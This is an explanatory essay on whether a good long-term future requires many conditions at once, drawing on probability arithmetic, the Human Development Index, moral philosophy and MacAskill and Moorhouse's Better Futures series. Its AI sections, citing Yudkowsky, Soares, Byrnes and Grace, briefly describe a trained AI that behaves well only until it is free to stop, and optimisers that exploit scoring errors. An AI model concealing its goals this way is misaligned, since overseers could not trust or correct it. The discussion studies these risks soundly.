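# Is a good future conjunctive? What utopian plans and intentional communities show

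## What it means to say that a good future needs many conditions at once

Philosophers disagree about how much has to go right for the long-term future to be good. Some think a good future is *conjunctive*, meaning that it requires several conditions at once, and failing any one of them is enough to miss it. For instance, a society might have peace and plenty but still lose most of its value because it treats some class of beings cruelly. An outcome is *disjunctive* if any one of several separate routes can lead to it. MacAskill (2025) defends a version of the conjunctive view in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, two of them co-written with Fin Moorhouse. In these essays, a "mostly-great" future has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, and a "eutopia" has at least 90% of it.

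The conjunctive view has two main rivals. One is that many quite different futures would be good. The other is that a society's capacity to notice and correct its errors matters more than its closeness to any ideal. The evidence comes from utopias that writers have imagined, small communities that tried to live by an ideal plan, and governments that tried to remake whole countries. How much this evidence should change anyone's mind depends on exactly what the conjunctive claim is, and it is easy to state the claim in a way that makes it true by definition and therefore uninformative.

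### The logic

Suppose a good future is one in which people are safe, they are free, and nobody suffers terribly. Then a future is not good if any one of these conditions fails. This is an instance of one of De Morgan's laws, and it holds whatever the conditions are. Three conditions that can each hold or fail give eight combinations, only one of which is good. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, and still only one is good. That there are many ways to go wrong and one way to go right follows from defining a good future as one that meets every condition, rather than from any fact about the world.

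A terrible future can also be defined so that it needs many conditions at once. If "terrible" means that everyone is poor, everyone is oppressed and nobody has any prospect of change, then only one of the eight possible combinations of these conditions is terrible. Human extinction has something of this form, since it requires the death of every person in every place.

People can sensibly argue about whether a good future must meet a single list of conditions or could meet any of several lists, each sufficient on its own, such as A and B and C, or D and E, or F and G and H. A contemplative religious society and a restless commercial one might both be good, for reasons that hardly overlap. Logicians can rewrite any combination of yes-or-no conditions as an "or" between several "ands", so the dispute comes down to how many lists there are, how long each one is, and which items appear on all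 of them. An item on every list, such as the absence of mass torture, is necessary whatever else varies. Someone can consistently think that a few such items exist and that good societies may otherwise differ almost without limit.

### The arithmetic of many conditions

Suppose a good future needs ten conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding. If they are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If either all of them hold or none do, the chance is 90%.

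The possible range is wider than those two figures suggest. If the conditions compete, so that securing one endangers another, the ten separate 10% chances of failure might never overlap. They would then add up to 100%, so exactly one condition would always fail, and the chance that all ten hold would be zero. Knowing that each condition is 90% likely therefore leaves the joint probability anywhere from 0 to 90%, depending on how the conditions are related.

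The safe way to calculate the chance of meeting every condition is to take them in order and estimate how likely each is, given that the earlier ones have held. If the first of ten conditions has a 90% chance, and meeting it raises the chance of each of the other nine to 99%, the chance of meeting all ten is about 82%. An honest and competent government has this kind of effect, making security, health and schooling all more likely, while a great war damages all three. Conditions can also conflict, as liberty and order sometimes do, so that meeting one makes another less likely. Nobody has good measurements of how these effects balance for whole civilisations, which is a reason to distrust any confident figure for a good future that comes from multiplying guesses.

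Whoever writes the list also partly decides how long it is. Peace can count as one condition or as a separate condition for each pair of great powers. Splitting it doesn't change how likely peace is, but if each item is still assigned 90%, the estimated probability of a good future falls with every split.

A good future is more likely if several alternative packages of conditions would each be enough to produce it. If there are three such packages, each with an independent 35% chance, the chance that at least one comes about is about 73%. Someone can therefore accept every condition and probability in a conjunctive writer's package and still be optimistic, because they think two other packages would also work.

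### How goods combine

So far we have treated each condition as either met or unmet. Most goods come in degrees, so it also matters how much a shortfall in one lowers the total value. Economists call two goods *substitutes* if more of one makes up for less of the other, and *complements* if a lack of one makes the other less valuable. Whether health and freedom, or happiness and variety, are substitutes or complements depends on the rule for combining them into a total.

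The table applies five rules to three imaginary societies, each scored from 0 to 1 on five goods. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, and it gives low scores even more weight than the geometric mean does.

| Rule | Four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 | Five scores of 0.74 | Five scores of 0.9 |
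|---|---|---|---|
| Average (arithmetic mean) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.59 |

Under the average, the society with one very bad score is still three-quarters of the way to the ideal, and under the geometric mean it stays above the halfway line that marks a mostly-great future. Under the other three rules it falls far below that line. The product also drops as the number of goods grows, even when every score is high. Five scores of 0.9 give 0.59, and ten give 0.35. MacAskill's toy model of the future's value is a product of this sort. Under both the minimum and the product, one flaw can ruin the whole, but the product gives a lower score than the minimum to a society that is fairly good at everything.

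Being conjunctive is thus a matter of degree. In *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (IHDI)*, Alkire and Foster (2010) describe a family of averages in which a single parameter sets how heavily low scores weigh. At 0 the result is the ordinary average, at 1 the geometric mean, and at 2 the harmonic mean. As the parameter increases without limit, the result approaches the minimum. They also treat the gap between the ordinary and geometric means as the share of achievement that a society wastes through unevenness. For the uneven society in the table, that share is about 22%.

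### A real case: the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had to choose such a rule for its Human Development Index, which combines countries' scores for health, education and income into one number. For twenty years the index used the ordinary average, which makes the three goods perfect substitutes, so a gain of 0.1 in the income score cancels a loss of 0.1 in the health score, whatever the country's existing levels of income and health. Critics objected to this from the start. The index's office reviewed past criticisms for the twentieth anniversary, according to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2011). One of the background papers, *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010), proposed the geometric mean, which UNDP adopted in 2010. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls this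 arguably the most significant innovation in measurement in that year's report.

Francisco Rodríguez, of the team behind the report, explained in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* (NYU Development Research Institute) that the team wanted *imperfect* substitutability, so that the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement in it. For example, the old formula gives 0.70 both to a country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and to a country with 0.7 on all three. The new formula still gives the even country 0.70 but gives the uneven one 0.62.

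A critic in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) agreed that perfect substitutability had been a dubious feature, but calculated that the new formula sharply lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa even with the data held constant. In VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion found that the new index implicitly placed over 17,000 times more value on an extra year of life in the richest country than in the poorest. This was partly because the income scale started at $163 a head, the lowest figure on record since 1980 according to The English School's *New HDI 2010*, which left the poorest country with an income score close to zero. When scores are multiplied, a small rise in a near-zero score greatly increases the total, so a few extra cents of income could raise the index there as much as an extra year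 of life.

Everyone in this dispute agreed that a country needs health, schooling and income. They disagreed about how steeply the total should fall when one is scarce, and more data on the countries would not have settled that. The same holds for claims about the far future. A writer who multiplies the dimensions of value has already assumed that they are strong complements, and readers can fairly ask why. The UNDP case only mildly supports the conjunctive view. UNDP decided that the average let countries offset a weakness too easily, but the rule it chose still lets them do so with larger gains elsewhere, unless one of the scores is zero.

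### Older forms of the claim

The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who holds in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that moral virtue lies in a mean between too much and too little, and that people can fail in many ways, "while to succeed is possible only in one way". Later in the same book, he says that anyone can get angry or give away money, but that getting the person, amount, moment, motive and manner all right at once is difficult, and so goodness is rare.

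Two qualifications in the text weaken the slogan considerably. Aristotle's mean is relative to the person, and is "not one, nor the same for all." A trainer, for example, will not prescribe the same amount of food for the wrestler Milo and for a beginner. Each case has one right answer, but that answer varies so much that there are a great many across cases. Aristotle adds that nobody blames a person who strays only a little from the mark, so acting well does not require hitting it exactly.

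Christian theologians turned the idea into a maxim. Pseudo-Dionysius, an unknown author whose works appeared in the fifth and sixth centuries, wrote that the good comes from "the one and the whole Cause" and evil from "many and partial defects" (in the translation published by CCEL, an online library of Christian classics). He was explaining what evil is, a lack of some good that ought to be present, not estimating how often it occurs. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas applied the maxim to human actions. His *Summa Theologiae*, in New Advent's English version of *Question 18. The good and evil of human acts, in general*, distinguishes four sources of an action's goodness: its existence as an action, its object (what the person does), its circumstances and its end. An action is good "simply", or without qualification, only if it is good in all four ways, so giving alms out of vanity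 is not, because of its end, and neither is stealing to give to the poor, because of its object.

Aquinas thinks a defective thing can still have some goodness. His example is a blind man, who has goodness inasmuch as he lives and lacks it inasmuch as he cannot see. For Aquinas, a thing must meet every condition to be called good, but the amount of good in it comes in degrees, and a defect does not remove all of it. Much of the modern argument depends on this distinction. A future with one serious flaw might not deserve to be called a eutopia and yet hold most of the value it could have had. The flaw would remove most of that value only under a rule such as multiplying the scores for each condition or taking the lowest one.

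Tolstoy opens *Anna Karenina* with the best-known version of this idea, that happy families are alike but each unhappy one has its own kind of unhappiness. Tolstoy goes further than Aquinas by claiming that the successes resemble one another. That does not follow from a list of conditions, because every happy family may need affection and enough money and still find them in ways that have nothing in common.

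Jared Diamond popularized the "Anna Karenina principle" in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), where he used it to explain why people have domesticated so few large animals. A candidate species must be easy to feed, grow fast, breed in captivity, have a tolerable temper, not panic and live in a suitable social order. The zebra fails on temper and has stayed wild. This claim can be tested, because anyone can check whether an animal is domesticated without consulting Diamond's list. It is much harder to judge whether a future is good independently of the conditions proposed for it. If a critic points to a society that lacks one of the conditions but seems good, a defender can always reply that it was not really good, which turns the claim back into a definition.

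### Four different claims

The claim that a good future needs many conditions at once is different from three other claims: that good futures are rare among the possible ones, that they are hard to describe, and that they are hard to sustain. Each of the four can be true when the others are false, but people often treat them as one claim. Aristotle, for example, goes from conditions to difficulty to rarity within a sentence.

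Needing many conditions at once is different from being rare, which means making up a small proportion of the possibilities. A winning lottery ticket is rare but has to satisfy only one condition, that its number comes up. A healthy body needs a heart, lungs, kidneys and much else to work at the same time, yet most people are in tolerable health on most days. Something rare among the possibilities can also still be likely when people are trying for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the essay in MacAskill's series that takes up this question, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers aimed at flight.

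How hard something is to describe depends on who is describing it, and doesn't show how hard it is to achieve. Few native speakers could write down the rules of grammar they follow every day. Nobody will ever build a perpetual-motion machine, though it takes only one sentence to describe.

Something can be hard to sustain even after it has been achieved. A pencil balanced on its point is easy to describe but will not stay up. The mathematician Vladimir Arnold gave a technical version of this idea, which he called the fragility of good things, in *Singularities of the Stability Boundary* (1986). At certain corners of the boundary between a system's stable and unstable settings, a small change is more likely to make the system unstable than stable. But "good" here means only "stable", and bad human institutions can also last, as slavery did for thousands of years.

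### Why people treat communities as experiments

An *intentional community*, often called a commune, is a group of mostly unrelated people who choose to live together for a shared purpose. Examples include the Shaker villages of the United States and the kibbutzim of Israel. The purposes of such communities have ranged from preparing for the Second Coming to sharing the housework fairly.

Intentional communities come closer than almost anything else to a trial of an ideal. The founders usually have a plan and often write it down. Volunteers then live by it, sometimes for decades, and enough groups have tried different rules that we can compare them. They are not scientific experiments, because nobody assigns members or rules at random, and each group lives inside a larger society that it did not design.

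The conjunctive and disjunctive views lead to different expectations about intentional communities. If a good communal life needs many conditions at once, failures should trace to different missing conditions, and successful communities should share a long list of features. If any of several combinations of conditions is enough, successful communities should fall into distinct types. A strict religious village and a loose secular cooperative, for example, could each do well without what holds the other together.

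It is hard to decide which communities succeeded. Most of the figures measure how long communities last, because historians can generally find out when one closed. But longevity is an imperfect measure of success. Members may leave a kind, well-run community because their children would rather live in a city, while members of a harsh one may stay for forty years because they gave it everything they owned and have nowhere else to go.

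## The view that a good future is a narrow target

Defenders of the conjunctive view argue mostly from thought experiments and simple mathematical models rather than from the history of communities or states. Their best-known argument is about artificial minds, and their most detailed is about a society in which everyone is happy.

### Minds with one value missing

The *fragility of value* is the claim that losing one of several dimensions of human value could remove nearly all the future's worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), named this claim. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that controls everything within its reach and shares all human values but one.

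If the missing value is boredom, the human dislike of repetition, the mind finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. If the mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, it feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend without having done any of these things. Yudkowsky also imagines the reverse, a mind that makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

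Yudkowsky thinks that "more than one possible 'single blow'" would be fatal, not that every loss would be. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose individual loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. He would also welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not begin to share. So he allows for an enormous variety of good futures, but thinks that only a narrow range of goals would lead a powerful mind to produce one of them.

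Yudkowsky expects a mind to lack even something as basic as boredom because valuable things come about when somebody who values them acts to create them, and evolution gave humans their particular taste for novelty by accident. An agent that only wants to maximise some quantity has a reason to explore until it finds a good option, and then to repeat that option forever. It would not repair its goals, because by its own standards nothing is wrong with them. Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts, so the essay states his position more than it proves it.

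All three examples remove a value completely. A score of zero on one dimension makes the total zero under a product, but also under a geometric mean, the fairly forgiving rule that UNDP chose for its Human Development Index. The examples therefore show at most that a few values are necessary. They don't show how much a society loses if it has somewhat less novelty or sympathy than it should, which is a much more common failing. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, has pressed Yudkowsky's supporters on how large an error has to be before it is ruinous. The examples also depend on a single agent having total control. Where power is spread among many people, a value that some of them neglect can survive among the others.

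### Measuring a future by gambles

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the second essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the broader claim that a future could lose most of its possible value even if humanity survives, grows rich and gives nearly everyone what they want.

Whether a good future is a narrow target depends on what "most of its value" means. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of near-term extinction at 0 and that of a best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They value any other future by finding a gamble between those two outcomes that is exactly as good as having that future for certain. If the gamble gives a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, the value is 0.3. A future is therefore mostly-great only if it is at least as good as a fifty-fifty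 gamble between the two.

The method comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for individual preferences. It works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects, so it does not cover the view that some futures are incomparable. It also addresses only which outcome is better, not what anyone ought to do. A person could hope for the gamble to happen and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

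In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" to test intuitions. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. They can choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether a guarantee of this future would be better than a gamble in which humanity has a 90% chance of dying out within a few hundred years and a 10% chance of reaching the very best outcome. Their own intuition strongly favours the common-sense utopia, but they end up thinking the intuition is mistaken.

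In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse wrote that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be such a future. "Narrow" also has a restricted sense here, because Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely mostly-great futures are if nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. They leave open whether people will try harder.

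### Flaws that a happy society might not notice

The two authors argue that, on most moral outlooks, the world has already lost a large share of the value it could have had. Many religious believers think most people follow the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year. Anyone who gives weight to animals has to consider the tens of billions that live in misery on farms each year. In earlier centuries people often saw nothing wrong with slavery or the subjugation of women, and sometimes even the victims did not. Societies have normally had severe flaws that few people noticed, so a rich future might have some too.

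The common-sense utopia has room for several:

- **Scale.** If more flourishing lives make a better world, a society that stays in the solar system could have less than a billionth of the value of one that fills the galaxy. Its citizens would not feel the lack, since extra people elsewhere would do nothing for them.
- **Population.** On the *total view*, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the ideal might be a vast number of modestly happy beings. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and the same population might make the world worse.
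- **Digital beings.** People might own conscious software and use it as they please. Or they might give it the vote, after which its numbers could grow until it controlled society and whatever is distinctive about human values disappeared.
- **Wellbeing.** Philosophers disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experience, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Money, health and education serve all three today. A civilisation that can design its own citizens would have to choose, and might fill the future with blissful machines that know and love nothing.
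- **Space.** If distant resources go to whoever arrives first, a few people could own nearly everything. If everyone gets an equal share, many shares may go to people who waste them. Either arrangement might become permanent.

A wrong attitude to time could do just as much harm. If future decision-makers discount benefits by 2% a year merely because they come later, they would value a benefit a thousand years away at about two billionths of its full worth, and would give it up for almost any nearer benefit.

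These examples show convincingly that contented people can be badly mistaken, but they are weaker evidence that a good future needs a long list of goods. Most of the examples concern questions on which moral theories disagree, and any one theory may set only a few conditions. A hedonist who accepts the total view, for instance, cares about how many beings there are and how happy they are, and has no basic objection to inequality. The list is long mainly because future people would have to answer many questions correctly. That is still a conjunction, but its parts are correlated in a way that separate goods might not be, because a society that reasons well about population is more likely to reason well about digital minds.

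Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest why a great future can seem closer than it is. People often believe that one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then raise their standards when they get it. We might do the same with whole societies. But rising standards could mean either that people have noticed a real shortfall or only that they are hard to please.

### The product model

The Forethought essay uses the toy model described earlier to explain how one flaw could do so much damage. In the model, the future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of its dimensions. All scores in that range are equally likely, the scores are independent, and the value of the future is their product.

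Each score averages 0.5, so with five dimensions the expected value of the future is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill here treat the 99.9th percentile, which is about 0.48, as the best feasible future. From the same assumptions, we calculate that about 1.5% of futures reach half of that value and so count as mostly-great. The table gives the results for other numbers of dimensions.

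| Dimensions | Average value | Best feasible value (99.9th percentile) | Share of futures with at least half the best feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

The mostly-great share falls fastest over the first few dimensions. After that, the best feasible value drops as well, which lowers the threshold for counting as mostly great. The essay's formal definition uses the stricter 99.99th percentile, which would raise the best feasible value for five dimensions to about 0.64 and cut the mostly-great share to about 0.6%.

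Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the value of a future to personal wealth, which has roughly the distribution we would expect if it were a product of many factors. People who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of them. But wealth is a means to other things, so how people acquire it tells us little about how ultimate goods combine. Their other comparison, to individual wellbeing, is more relevant. Someone with good health, work and friendships who suffers from severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives. Many readers will agree, but this is an appeal to judgement, and the loss seems large rather than nearly total.

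The results also depend heavily on the assumption that a civilisation is as likely to score 0.1 on a dimension as 0.9. If every score instead fell between 0.5 and 1, the average value with five dimensions would be 0.24 rather than 0.03, and about 14% of futures would be mostly-great. Nobody knows which range is right. The model shows what follows from strong complementarity and frequent failure, but both are assumptions.

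Another difficulty is that no score can be negative, so no future in the model is worse than extinction, though a civilisation that spread intense suffering across many planets surely would be. Allowing negative scores doesn't help, because two terrible scores would then multiply to give a good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider futures worse than extinction elsewhere in the essay, and in one of their worked examples the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. MacAskill says that the series is mainly about improving good futures, and he tentatively estimates that bads such as suffering deserve four to ten times the weight of goods. Including futures worse than extinction would make the average outcome worse than the model implies, which supports the idea that much could go wrong. It would also make it less clear that we should hope for a larger and more powerful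 civilisation.

### Whether a fragile future can be improved

MacAskill uses the low expected value of the future as a reason to try to raise that value. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would then add 2 percentage points of that value (20% of 10%). Raising surviving futures to the best feasible value would add 72 points (80% of 90%), or 36 times as much.

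In August 2025, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied in the comments on the forum summary that extreme fragility undermines this case. If value is the product of a great many factors, most of them will still be wrong after any one improvement. Multiplying the future's value by ten might only raise it from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth. Shulman argued that far more is at stake in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining lead people to get most things right, because preventing one disaster there, such as a permanent and capricious dictatorship, could save nearly the whole optimum.

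MacAskill answered that it depends on the number of factors. He conceded the point for a hundred factors, but thought that with five an improvement might still be worth a good deal. This fits the model, where guaranteeing a perfect score on one of five factors doubles the expected value from 1/32 to 1/16. With a hundred factors the expected value also doubles, but it starts at less than a trillionth of a trillionth. He added that people could concentrate on worlds in which society has got all but one of the factors right, or could act to raise all of them together.

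That last suggestion drops the assumption that the scores are independent, which also has a large effect on the result. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill (2025) calculates the opposite extreme, where the five scores are always equal. The expected value rises from 1/32 to 1/6, even though the average of each score is unchanged. About 13% of futures would then reach half of the new best feasible value, compared with 1.5% when the scores are independent. Real factors are presumably somewhere in between, because things like honest government help with many problems at once, so the independent version is probably too pessimistic.

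If getting everything right together is so valuable, the same calculation implies that it could be better for one person to make all the important decisions than for many people to share them, even if that person does slightly worse on each decision on average. MacAskill points this out but urges caution, citing the terrible record of centralised power. The calculation favours a single ruler only if someone who judges well on one question also tends to judge well on the rest, and history gives little reason to expect that of dictators.

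### Fussy and easygoing moral views

Someone can reject the product model and still think the target is narrow. In the most general part of their case, Moorhouse and MacAskill examine moral views by type. They call a view *fussy* if it counts few likely futures as close to the best feasible value, and *easygoing* if it counts many. They conclude that nearly all plausible views are fussy, including most of those designed to be easygoing.

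On a *linear* view, such as classical utilitarianism, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Even a civilisation that used every galaxy would fall far short if one way of arranging matter yields much more value than almost any other, unless it found that arrangement and used it nearly everywhere.

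The evidence that some uses of resources are much better than others is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell and Dostoevsky on moments of ecstasy worth years of ordinary life, and concede that both were probably exaggerating. However, the gap doesn't have to be very large for the argument to work. If ordinary good uses of resources have less than half the value of the best use, a universe full of them is not mostly-great.

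Linear views imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Many people find this absurd, which is one reason to prefer a *bounded* view, on which value approaches a ceiling as good things accumulate.

If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so for practical purposes value is again linear in what humanity contributes. An easygoing view therefore has to put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, and low enough for a modest civilisation to get near it.

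It then has to combine goods and bads, which it can do in two ways. If one unit is the good in a common-sense utopia around one star, and *x* units have a value of *x*/(1 + *x*), then one unit is worth 0.5, nine units are worth 0.9, and no amount is worth more than 1. Suppose a civilisation spreads over 10²² stars and things go well at all but one, which contains one unit of bad.

*Separate aggregation* applies the formula to the goods and the bads separately and then subtracts. The goods come to almost exactly 1 and the bads to 0.5, so the total is just below 0.5. One bad star in ten thousand billion billion is enough to keep the future from being mostly-great. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the formula once, which gives almost exactly 1. If a tenth of all the stars were bad, joint aggregation would still give almost 1, while separate aggregation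 would give almost 0.

Joint aggregation with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution is therefore easygoing, and it is the only kind of view in the survey that clearly is. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is implausible, partly because of a problem they call "scale-tipping". If millions of galaxies of good exactly cancel millions of galaxies of bad, the total is zero, and adding one happy solar system makes the whole future mostly-great. Views based only on the difference humanity makes can also rank an option above one that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. And if goods have a ceiling while bads have no floor, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, which makes extinction look attractive.

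OscarD, a commenter on the forum summary, thought separate aggregation was the less plausible of the two, partly because it's unclear whether to add up moments, lives or galaxies. He proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. This avoids scale-tipping because one extra solar system hardly changes either number. MacAskill said the proposal was close to a theory of the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng and agreed that it avoids scale-tipping, but replied that it still has to focus on the difference humanity makes to the universe and would probably favour near-term extinction.

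This survey is the most careful argument for a narrow target, but it works by elimination, and every candidate has a serious flaw. The linear view ranks a near-certainty of extinction above a guaranteed paradise. Separate aggregation lets one bad star spoil a universe. Scale-tipping doesn't seem much worse than these. A reader who is more confident that the common-sense utopia is mostly-great than in any principle about aggregation can reject the argument's conclusion and accept an awkward easygoing view. Counting the kinds of view that survive doesn't help either, since the true theory might lie in a narrow slice of the possible ones.

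Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider uncertainty about which view is right. They give equal weight to three views. The common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view, 0.8 on a view with both a ceiling and a floor, and 0.8 on a view with only a ceiling. The average is 0.53, just enough to be mostly-great. They reject this averaging because it treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view, however large the universe turns out to be. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under simple averaging, that discovery would have made the unbounded view count for less than a billionth as much as before in choices about outcomes of a fixed size.

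Moorhouse and MacAskill's preferred methods give unbounded views more influence, at least when choosing among futures better than extinction. But those methods give different results. Suppose one option gives a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction, and another gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the first. A method that equalises how much each view's values vary makes the two nearly equal, and comparing the views in pairs favours the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion from this, which seems right.

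### Many routes to ruin

All of this assumes that humanity survives. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that survival is the narrow target. He put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, at over 90% within the lifetimes of people now living. He argued that ruin is disjunctive because avoiding it requires a long list of things to go right. He was replying to readers who thought he was predicting an unlikely chain of accidents.

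On his list, there must be a safe way to use such a system, and a leading organisation must know about it and accept it. That organisation needs a large enough lead over its competitors to solve *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem in time, and managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. The team must not split up or leak its methods, and governments must not interfere. Failure at any one of these could be enough to cause ruin.

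Yudkowsky calls a common mistake in arguments of this kind the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In his account, quoted in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the mistake has three parts. People multiply the probabilities of successive stages without updating enough on the success of the earlier ones. They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. They also tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a long enough list of stages makes any outcome look impossible. Critics normally bring this charge against arguments that AI disaster is unlikely, but it applies equally well to an argument that survival is unlikely.

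Soares anticipated the charge and accepted part of it. He wrote that the conditions are correlated because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and he took the response to COVID-19 as a sign that it is not very competent. Some of them also trade off, since a good enough technical solution could make up for poor coordination. He concluded that listing more problems could never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. This is a fair defence, but it means that his pessimism now rests mostly on one judgement about competence, and little on the number of conditions.

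Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, makes a related criticism even though he shares much of Soares's pessimism. He says many of the routes to ruin depend on alignment being hard, so the argument is less disjunctive than it seems. With ten routes, each with an independent 50% chance of leading to ruin, the chance of escaping all ten is about one in a thousand. But if the routes are open only when alignment is hard, and there is a 60% chance that it is, the chance of ruin is about 60%, and adding ten more routes would barely change it. Byrnes thinks alignment is in fact hard, so this doesn't reassure him, but for anyone else the main question is whether he is right about that.

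Byrnes also thinks the target is wider than Yudkowsky supposes. A powerful AI would not need exactly the right values if it wanted to hand its power to some person, institution or process of reflection and then respect the result. MacAskill's "viatopia", a society that can steer itself towards good outcomes without knowing them in advance, rests on a similar hope. More basically, Byrnes thinks the goodness of the future may be too incoherent to work as a scale. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a particular future has 40% or 60% of the best feasible value, and so no fact about how narrow the target is.

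## The view that many different futures would be good

Each of Yudkowsky's imaginary minds lacks one value entirely, and Katja Grace doubts that a modern AI would make that kind of mistake. In a short 2019 essay, she suggested that people leave out whole values when they try to list everything they care about from memory. She suggested that a program that learns from many examples is more likely to get values slightly wrong, as it might a face, than to omit one.

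### A slightly wrong face

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that Yudkowsky's method would also show that human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But forgetting the nose is a mistake a child makes when drawing from memory. Almost none of the faces she saw on a website that generates pictures of imaginary people had an odd shape, though one was made of neon green goo. She concludes that we can learn little about smaller errors from Yudkowsky's examples. She could not think of a small difference in values that would be catastrophic. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little more about satisfaction relative to joy, and neither sounds to her like the end of everything good.

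Grace accepts that training could go wrong in two ways. A system trained on a finite number of examples will learn something a little different from what its makers wanted, though more data reduces the difference. More seriously, training might accidentally produce a system with quite different values, which could be almost anything. Such a system would understand its situation and behave well only until it was free to stop.

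She also denies that human values are a single point that an AI has to hit. Two people would probably still disagree after reflecting for as long as they liked, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a region, and an AI whose values fell inside it would be no more worrying than a future shaped by other people. This argument only compares AI with people, so it doesn't show that the region is a wide target. On the fussy views that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, a future shaped by most people's values would also lose most of its potential value. Grace replies that anyone who believes this has a problem that isn't specific to AI.

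In the 2019 essay, she thought that even if an AI's somewhat mistaken values became permanent, people might recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one they could have imagined after thousands of years of trying. One commenter answered that our ancestors would see today's clean water and plentiful food as a wondrous utopia, yet we still want to do better. Both could be right, because a future can be wonderful by present standards and still have less than half of the best feasible value, as Moorhouse himself allows. The disagreement is partly about whether to compare the future with what people have now or with the best they could have.

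### Typical faces and extreme ones

Nate Soares was unimpressed by the faces and said he would take notice when the image a model rated as the most face-like possible looked human. A model can be good at telling faces from other things and still give its highest score to an image no person would recognise as a face. Researchers searching for the images that most strongly activate parts of a vision network have often found noise and meaningless fine patterns.

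This matters because an agent that tries to make the future as good as possible looks for the future it scores highest. If it has learned to score futures roughly as people would, its scores for ordinary futures may be nearly right. But the highest-scoring future may well rank first because the agent scored it wrongly, and a more thorough search finds bigger mistakes.

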